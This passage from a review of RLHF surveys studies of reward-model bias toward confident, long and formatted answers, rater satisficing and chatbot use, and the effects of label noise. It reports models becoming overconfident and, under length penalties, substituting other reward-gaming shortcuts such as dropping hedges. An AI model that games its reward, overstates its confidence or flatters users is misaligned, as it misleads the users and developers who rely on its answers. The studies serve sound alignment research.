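where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. A model that always claims 95% confidence and is right 75% of the time has an error of 0.20.

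If reward models prefer confident answers, RLHF should make models overconfident. Leng and colleagues compared public models before and after preference training and found that their stated confidence was spread across the scale before training but clustered near the top afterwards. They then ran the training themselves and concluded that standard RLHF harms calibration, but their results are more mixed. For Llama3-8B, the calibration error fell in nine of twelve tests. On grade-school maths problems, with the model reasoning step by step, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

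The improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 55% to 74% on those problems. The model's average stated confidence, roughly estimated by adding the calibration error to the accuracy, was about 98% before training and nearly 100% after. For Mistral-7B, the other model trained, most of the changes were small increases in calibration error.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six more recent models on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They compared the base version of each model, which had only learned to predict text, with the finished chat version. They measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to each answer option.

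| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, chat version | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

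Calibration got worse in every model, and also got worse when the researchers asked for confidence as a percentage. The chat versions also expressed more confidence in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied it. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked.

This evidence does not show how much of the overconfidence comes from human raters, because the comparison covers both imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that reinforcement learning would cause overconfidence under almost any reward. Imitation teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning shifts probability towards whatever scores best. In the running example, strong optimisation turned a 60–40 preference into an 88–12 policy.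 This sharpening makes a model overconfident even if no rater favoured a confident tone.

Two other findings fit this explanation. When Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B further imitation training after reinforcement learning, its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning were about 3% more accurate than those trained by imitation, but most of their confidence scores were close to 1. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to a further cause. Most benchmarks that developers use give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

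In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used RLHF to train a small Llama model against one of the five reward models that penalised hedging, and its average stated confidence stayed at 0.80. But they started from a finished chat model, which may have already learned to express high confidence.

The confidence that frontier models express can still be uninformative. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six of them judged writers' ages. For five, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or slightly misleading, although some models were consistently more confident than others. This is one unusual task, so the result is weak evidence about confidence in general. The recent measurements show that reward models still penalise hedging and that chat models are still overconfident, but the link between the two is much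 less certain.

### Length and formatting

Length is another cue that raters can see without checking anything. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied it in *A Long Way to Go* using three datasets. Only WebGPT, a set of answers to general questions, had labels from hired raters. Those raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. RLHF then increased the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

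Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after RLHF. If training had improved qualities other than length, the reward should have risen in this comparison too. Only 2% of the reward gain remained for WebGPT, compared with 27% for a set of synthetic conversations and 53% for answers to technical questions, where the labels came from users' upvotes.

They also discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT questions, the resulting policy beat the base policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and may themselves have been biased towards longer answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained on the length reward also did better than a method that drew eight answers and kept the longest, even though that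 method's answers were longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the base policy led the model to add description instead of repeating itself.

Raters also like structure. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters picked it 65.5% of the time in the training data analysed for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Reward models trained on that data chose the structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time in a controlled test where the two versions were otherwise similar. The majority of people judging those versions disagreed with the reward models in only about 15% of cases. The heavy use of bullet points in chatbot answers may reflect what people want, at least when they compare two answers.

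Other formatting preferences are harder to defend. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) found that adding a docstring (a description attached to a function) to code raised a reward model's score, while adding a bare comment line lowered it. Correcting for length cannot remove this preference, because the two additions can be the same length.

Length bias has partly reversed since 2023. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer. An older model strongly favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. They sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one, which is worse for a user than a little extra reading.

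### Correcting for length

One remedy is to balance the comparisons, discarding examples until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this on all three datasets. On the technical questions it worked well. The trained policy gave shorter answers than before and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Either length carried much of the usable information in that dataset or the reward model had learned little else. (Reward models also tend to fall back on length when their labels are noisy.)

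Subtracting a penalty for each token is simpler because it doesn't change the reward model. When Singhal and colleagues penalised length, training failed on two of the three datasets because the reward stopped improving. Lamparth and colleagues got the penalty to work. Increasing it shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but also raised stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered accuracy on open trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy had changed.

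They call this reward bias substitution. Training still rewards the policy for scoring well, so when a penalty blocks one easy way to raise the score, the policy learns another. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model already favours answers without them. A length penalty could encourage sycophancy in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues examined replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training run, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

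These side effects are easy to miss because developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, not on the answers that a policy produces when trained against it. Lamparth and colleagues retested one published correction that reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt, and three of those had a stronger length preference than before. Best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt, so the correlation across prompts was the wrong measure. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed had enough evidence to rule out substitution.

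*BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark of Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. The benchmark has the advantage of using real choices, but a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

### Rewarding honest confidence

For stated confidence, Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model on copies of each comparison with confidence scores attached, teaching it to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score during the policy's training:

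adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer scoring one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

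On a set of common-sense questions, ordinary RLHF left Llama3-8B with a calibration error of 0.173. Retraining the reward model reduced this to 0.121, and adjusting the reward score instead reduced it to 0.046, with no loss of accuracy. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model's score fell slightly, from 14.6 to 14.1 with retraining and to 13.7 with the adjustment.

The corrections hardly improved how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the common-sense questions, the ordinary RLHF model had higher confidence in the right one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 56% with the retrained reward model and 58% with the adjusted score. The corrected models' confidence had come down to match their average accuracy, which helps a user decide how far to trust the model overall but not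 which answer to check. Both methods also treat the answers the reward model scores highest as the good ones, so if raters have preferred a fluent mistake, the correction teaches the model to be confident about it.

Where a program can check the answer, developers can reward confidence directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses schemes of this kind. In one family, a model with a true chance p of being right and a stated confidence c expects a reward proportional to

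(pk + 1) · ln(ck + 1) − ck

where k is a positive constant. The maximum is at c = p, so honesty pays best, but the penalties on either side are unequal. With k = 10 and a true chance of 50%, claiming 30% costs about 1.6 times as much as claiming 70%. A model that is unsure of its own chances therefore does better to err towards overconfidence.

Even a balanced scheme can reward only the levels of confidence that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained with calibration rewards was 39.1% less accurate on a harder set of maths problems, but only 9.7% less confident on average. The proposed fix is to first train the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. This improved all five calibration methods tested without reducing accuracy.

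### When confidence and detail are worth rewarding

Raters are sometimes right to use these cues. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, and Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate. When Hosking and colleagues counted factual errors themselves, they found fewer in answers written in complex language, but crowdworkers' estimates of errors barely varied with complexity. The crowdworkers would have judged accuracy better if they had given complexity some weight.

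Fein and colleagues found the same problem in reward models. To correct it, they compare the model's internal activity on two sets of answers, such as hedged and direct ones, and take the average difference as a direction. Subtracting the part of the activity that lies along this direction removes the preference without retraining. This worked well for hedging. The corrected models still scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, and scored hedged answers higher on those they had got wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

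Stated confidence was harder to correct. The researchers labelled correct answers as low, medium or high confidence, and measured how closely each reward model's preferred label tracked its ability to pick the right answer. For one model, the full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because that model's preference for confidence had partly reflected its ability to pick the right answer. A half-strength correction left that model's correlation intact. Developers therefore need to measure how informative confidence is in a particular reward model before deciding how much of the preference to remove.

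## Raters who skip effort

A rater who judges by tone or length is often avoiding work. To compare two answers about a drug interaction properly, the rater has to read both, find the claims on which they differ and look those claims up. Either way, the rater submits a single click, and the reward model is trained the same way on a label that took ten seconds as on one that took ten minutes.

### Satisficing

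Survey researchers faced this problem before RLHF existed. When a good answer takes thought, some respondents settle for an acceptable one. Jon Krosnick called this satisficing in 1991. Respondents may think only briefly about part of what is relevant, or not think at all. Typical signs are choosing the first option that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, and giving every item in a list a similar score. Satisficing is more likely when the question is harder and when respondents are less able or less motivated.

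Rating chatbot answers encourages satisficing because the answers can run to many paragraphs, their subjects are often unfamiliar to the rater, and the pay may reward speed. If a comparison pays 50 cents, a rater who skims each pair in one minute earns $30 an hour, while one who spends five minutes per pair checking facts earns $6.

Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but time limits can bring it back. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it covered many kinds of data work, so the figures may not hold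 for RLHF raters.

The harm from skipping the check depends on what raters do instead. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a longer, wrong one, and those who check pick the correct answer 80% of the time. The table shows how often the correct answer wins when some raters skip the check, with the resulting reward gap in brackets.

| Share of raters who skip the check | They click at random | They pick the longer answer 80% of the time |
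|---|---|---|
| None | 80% (+1.39) | 80% (+1.39) |
| 30% | 71% (+0.90) | 62% (+0.49) |
| 60% | 62% (+0.49) | 44% (−0.24) |

Raters who click at random shrink the gap in votes between the better and worse answers but don't reverse it. Raters who pick the longer answer reverse the gap when the worse answer is longer and they outnumber the careful raters. Raters who always pick the answer on the left have the same effect as random clickers, provided that the software shuffles the positions.

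### Summaries copied from the source

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues encountered what may be an early case of satisficing. They used 60,000 comparisons to train language models to summarise texts, and the models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source and skip any irrelevant opening. The raters judged these summaries very good.

The researchers suspected that the raters were relying on a simple rule. A rater has to read the source closely and compare meanings to confirm that a rephrased summary is accurate, but can check a copied sentence at a glance because the same words appear in the source. Raters may therefore have treated copying as a sign of accuracy, and the policy learned to copy.

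Preferring summaries that copy sentences from the source is quite a good rule, since a copied sentence is rarely false. But the researchers wanted summaries that condensed the text, and they often disagreed with the raters about which summary was best. Nobody tested whether low effort explained the raters' choices. Raters who had read every word might still have preferred copied sentences if they cared most about accuracy.

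### How firmly raters hold their choices

A rater who barely considered a choice might not notice if someone later presented the opposite choice as theirs. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs for the rejected ones. The participants missed 87% of the swaps.

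*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this experiment to RLHF. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked for a written reason. On four of each person's pages, the software showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unnoticed. No answer was longer than 500 characters, so fatigue from reading long texts is an unlikely explanation.

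One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of a link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Most of the written reasons were less striking. Language models sorted them by which answer they described, and a manual check followed.

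| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons too vague to trace to either answer | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only about a fifth of cases. In a third, they described the answer they had chosen, which suggests that they remembered their choice and hardly read the new page. Reading so little is a kind of low effort, but it doesn't indicate a weak preference. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed at the time and said nothing, as paid workers might when the software seems to have made a mistake.

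Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether a rater silently notices the swap, because a rater who doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label in the data. But real projects don't swap answers after the rater chooses, so the label that would reach a reward model is the original choice. The experiment did not test whether participants would have made the same choice again. Wu also acknowledges that professional rating software often keeps both answers on screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

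The sample is small too. Eleven people made all 18 objections, so a few more alert participants would have changed the rate noticeably. The reported margin of error, from 86% to 94%, treats the 200 swaps as independent although each person saw four. A larger study might well change the figure, but it would probably still find that most swaps draw no objection. The result is good evidence that people give plausible reasons for choices they did not make, but much weaker evidence that the choices themselves were arbitrary. Developers should be wary of treating written reasons as proof that a rater thought carefully.

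A less prominent number in the same study bears more directly on the labels. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. If both sets of raters erred independently and equally often, each picked the better answer about 67% of the time. The figure doesn't reveal which group was careless, or whether many of the pairs simply had no better answer. (Wu separately measured how wrong labels affect a reward model.)

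### No opinion and an unusual opinion

Raters who make an effort may still give arbitrary labels if they have no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same survey question twice, months apart, gave nearly random answers on some issues. They seemed to have no opinion but answered because someone had asked. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often do the same, especially on questions about values.

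A single label cannot distinguish a rater with no opinion from one with a minority opinion, since both may disagree with everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues' solution is to ask the same question again. If a rater chooses answer B with probability q each time, independently, the chance of making the same choice twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

A rater with no opinion has q = 0.5 and repeats the choice half the time. A rater who firmly prefers B has q = 0.9 and repeats the choice 82% of the time, even if everyone else prefers A.

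Repeating questions matters because the usual check, comparing each rater with the majority, can remove the wrong people. If the majority prefers A, a rater who clicks at random agrees with it 50% of the time, while a rater who picks B 90% of the time agrees with it only 10% of the time. A developer who drops the raters with the lowest agreement will drop the one who prefers B first and may keep the one who clicks at random.

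Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated questions in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no opinion. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot. One rater, for example, scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. In the last case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

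These counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. The researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they put every greeting in the "no opinion" group. A greeting's score may also depend on which other replies the rater had recently seen. The 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they cannot show how common inconsistency is.

Another test of raters' effort is whether they score a reworded question consistently. PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where the same person had scored both versions, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a close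 paraphrase. A rater who didn't understand the technical language could easily have given such different scores without being lazy.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Inconsistent scores can also change the group's verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the verdicts stricter.

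The figure is less decisive than it looks, because it does not come from repeated questions. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance for a random set of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can get the same ratio as a rater who isn't paying attention, while one who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 looks perfectly consistent.

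The filter was also crude, removing every rater whose inconsistency was above the median, or about half of the group. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, while drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Some of the changes may therefore come from using only half of a group that disagrees, whichever half it is.

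The stricter verdicts also don't prove that inconsistent raters are more permissive. People who score at random on a harm scale from 0 to 100 average about 50. If careful raters score most prompts higher than that, random scorers will look permissive even though they have no leaning. Carelessness can therefore shift the average on a harm scale in a particular direction, whereas random clicking between two answers only pulls the split towards 50–50.

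Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, because it remained among raters who passed attention checks and scored the clear cases consistently. Age, education, politics and the other traits they examined also explained very little of it, so developers probably can't avoid the problem by screening out a certain kind of person. They say it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

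Repeating questions catches raters who click at random but misses those who follow a fixed shortcut, whose errors are more dangerous. A rater who always picks the longer answer, for example, will make the same choice every time and pass the test.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also save effort by handing the task to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how often crowdworkers do this. In June 2023 they paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. Then they trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

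The classifier marked 21 of the 46 summaries as machine-written when the researchers counted anything above 50% probability, and 15 when they required 98%. That gives the range of 33–46%. Keystroke records supported the classifier, which labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. The range reflects only the choice of threshold. Allowing for the small sample as well, the true share could be from 20% to 61%.

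A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), used the same task on Prolific. When nothing discouraged them, between 28% and 35% of workers used a chatbot, depending on the sample and the counting method. Asking workers not to use one and making the text harder to copy cut the rate by almost half. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot helped little. Of 31 workers who had given themselves away by finishing impossibly fast or pasting in traces of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

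These rates may not apply to raters. People asked to write a summary are strongly tempted to use a chatbot, because it does in seconds what would take them several minutes. For a simple comparison, clicking at random is even quicker than pasting two answers into a chatbot. But raters are also tempted to use a chatbot when a project asks them to explain their choices or write critiques, as many now do.

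For the news article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who had worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and regularly lost their jobs over it. Another admitted using AI and provided what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

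Cox's report shows that the practice persists despite rules against it, but a few interviews can't show how common it is. The number of dismissals can't either, because it counts only the people who were caught. According to an internal document, reviewers were not to rely on AI detectors. Contractors said the reviewers looked for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. If a rater compared responses without writing an explanation, reviewers would have only the speed of the work to go on.

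Using a chatbot does not necessarily make an individual piece of work worse. In the Prolific study, machine-written summaries kept 40% of the key terms from the original abstract, compared with 31% for human-written ones, but the machine-written summaries were much more alike. If many raters consult the same chatbot, its errors will appear in all their labels, and developers will treat those labels as the independent opinions of many people.

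Another contractor, who had rated answers for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Deliberately reversed labels weaken the measured preference about twice as much as random ones. If 10% of raters always reverse their true preference, a 60% preference falls to 58%, compared with 59% if they click at random. In small numbers, such raters weaken the reward signal without adding a new bias to the reward model.

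### Errors that raters share

A shared shortcut can make raters agree more than careful work would. Suppose the longer answer is the better one in exactly half of all comparisons. Careful raters who independently pick the better answer 80% of the time agree with one another on 68% of comparisons. Raters who skip the reading and independently pick the longer answer 95% of the time agree on about 90%, although they are right only half the time. InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with one another more often than its screened raters did, which shows that screened raters don't always agree more, though it needn't mean that the unscreened raters took shortcuts.

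Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could be another source of shared errors. Raters often work for the same few suppliers, under similar quotas and with similar material. If months of distressing content or pressure change what they like in an answer, many raters' preferences may shift in the same direction. Checks that use only labels from the same workforce would miss that shift.

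In one model, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters who skip effort, which raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The overall preference for that kind of answer rises by f × δ. If a fifth of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap goes from 0 to about 0.12.

Similarity between raters also makes a large workforce less informative than it appears. The standard correction from survey statistics is

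effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of raters, n the size of each group that shares conditions, and ρ the correlation between the judgments of people in the same group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, the judgments carry as much information as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't alter the average shift of f × δ. It does mean that a developer who assumes 1,000 independent opinions will be far too confident in the result.

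All of these values are illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of ρ or δ for RLHF raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from studies and news reports about content moderators, who removed violent or abusive material under high quotas and with little psychological support. Some of the same companies also supply RLHF raters, and rating can involve prompts about abuse or suicide. But there is no direct evidence that strain has changed RLHF raters' preferences, or that such a change has affected any particular model.

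It is also uncertain how strain would change raters' preferences, if it changes them at all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect raters under strain to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and to like practical redirection less. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers to personal questions contained more emotional validation, which would fit this prediction, but ordinary politeness explains the finding just as well. An exhausted rater might instead favour whichever answer is quicker to read.

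If their hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for answers that validate the user should grow with the time spent on distressing material. Testing this would require records of what each rater saw and when, which belong to the AI companies and their suppliers. A steady preference over time, after allowing for changes in the prompts and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Outside researchers could run a smaller test by having the same people judge matched sets of answers at the start and end of a long shift.

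## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Suppose careful raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, and a software fault then reverses one label in five at random. The better answer is still recorded as preferred in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons, and reversed labels add another 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total of 68%. The reward model learns the log-odds of this preference as the gap between the two scores, so the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, though the better answer still scores higher.

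Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the general rule. If p is the true preference and ε the share of labels flipped, the recorded preference is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If each label is flipped with probability ε, the preference rate in the labels is 1 − 2ε times as far from an even split as the true rate. It stays on the same side of 50% as the true rate as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Inattentive raters have the same effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who judges carefully on a fixed share of comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. A rater who is careful 60% of the time has the same effect as flipping 20% of the labels.

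Random flips do harm by shrinking large reward gaps more than small ones. When 20% of labels flip, the gap for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.24, but the gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 1.35. No preference can produce a gap above ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The reward model therefore scores a dangerous answer that nearly everyone rejects only moderately below the alternative.

A bias, by contrast, can reverse the ranking of two answers, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. Suppose unbiased raters would choose an answer that agrees with the user 35% of the time, which is log-odds of about -0.6. If the raters' preference for agreement adds 1.0, the log-odds rise to 0.4 and they choose that answer 60% of the time. With 100 labels, the developer's estimate of that percentage would usually fall between 50% and 70%, leaving some doubt about which answer is better. With 10,000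 labels, it would usually fall between 59% and 61%, and the developer would be sure of the wrong ranking.

The same bias leaves many rankings intact. Agreeing answers that should lose by more than 1.0 still lose, though by a smaller margin. Rankings reverse only where the correction was better by less than 1.0, which means unbiased raters would have chosen it between 50% and 73% of the time. This can happen even if raters don't influence one another because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, independent errors also survive averaging if they persistently lean the same way.

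### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment showed that raters rarely notice a swapped answer, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu made five versions of the full HH-RLHF training set of 160,800 comparisons, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random, and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) several times on each version. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

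The main measure was the reward margin, the average difference between a model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. According to a curve fitted to the results, flipping 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's margin, and flipping 32.6% halved Gemma's. Under the formula above, the gap for a single pair should halve at about 15% flips if the true preference is 95%, and at just under 25% if it is close to even. DeBERTa did about as well as predicted and Gemma did better. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but the two models also differ in design, so this comparison is weak evidence for a trend.

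DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scored the chosen answer higher, changed much less.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the model changed its ranking of about one test pair in nine but lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. Of every 100 pairs, about six went from right to wrong and about five from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs. Still, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to suspect the labels.

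Reward models trained on corrupted labels were less confident. A model trained on clean labels ranked 39% of test pairs correctly with high confidence, but one trained with half the labels flipped did so for almost none. The share of pairs ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise.

The correlation between scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.29 at 30% flips. At 50% it fell back to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together near zero, but the rank correlation was 0.39. Labels flipped half the time contain no information, so the model can't have learned this ordering from them. The ordering presumably comes from the model's design or earlier training. Length bias in a reward model therefore doesn't always mean that raters preferred long answers.

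### Errors on close pairs

Raters are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are close in quality. To imitate this, Wu flipped the labels of the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward margins. In a separate run, Wu flipped the 30% with the largest margins. Flipping the close pairs almost destroyed the reward signal in both models. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, nearly as many as when Wu flipped half of all labels at random. Flipping the clear pairs changed the ranking of only 23% of test pairs.

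Wu's experiment is an extreme version of what tired raters do. A rater who can't tell two answers apart gets about half of the labels wrong, but Wu reversed every label in the close group, so the model was trained on a systematic error.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports a less extreme test with a milder result. It used a large reward model as the source of correct labels and added three kinds of error: random label flips, mistakes that were more frequent when the two answers had similar scores, and random noise added to the scores before comparing them. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm to the trained policy. The simulated raters were never more likely to choose the worse answer than the better one, even on the closest pairs. Together, the two experiments suggest that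 errors on close pairs are especially harmful when they favour the worse answer, not simply because the pairs are close.

### A rising score from a useless model

Wu then checked whether the corrupted reward models would choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted model picked the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and a clean reward model scored the picks. When the clean model chose the answers itself, its score for the picks rose by 0.335 as the pool grew from 1 answer to 64. When a model trained on 50% flipped labels chose them, the clean model's score did not rise, so the picks were no better than random. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the pool grew.

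The score rises because the highest of 64 numbers is on average larger than the highest of two, even if the numbers are random. A developer therefore learns nothing about a reward model from seeing best-of-N raise its score. The 0.335 figure is also too favorable, since a clean model both made the choices and judged them. The judge was also trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so it would share any bias already in them.

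### Why other studies find reward models robust

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance drops little until 30–40% of labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

Those percentages overstate how much the models learned, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that fell from 67%, about where Wu's DeBERTa started, to guessing would still keep 75% of its best accuracy. The lowest figure, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, could therefore mean that the model learned little. Most of the other figures were above 90%, which does indicate robustness.

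*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also supports this. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on data with 25% random label noise. The model scored 80.4% on a standard benchmark, close to the result with clean labels. Accuracy fell more on difficult chat and reasoning questions than on safety questions, where the better answer is presumably more obvious.

Shen and colleagues' explanation also accounts for Wu's results. Flipping more labels moved the reward models' predicted preferences towards 50% but not past it. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so it doesn't change when a preference shrinks from 80% to 68%. The margin measures the size of the gap, so it falls as soon as the preference shrinks. Shrinking can also improve calibration. On one dataset, flipping 30% of labels cut calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model had been overconfident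 before.

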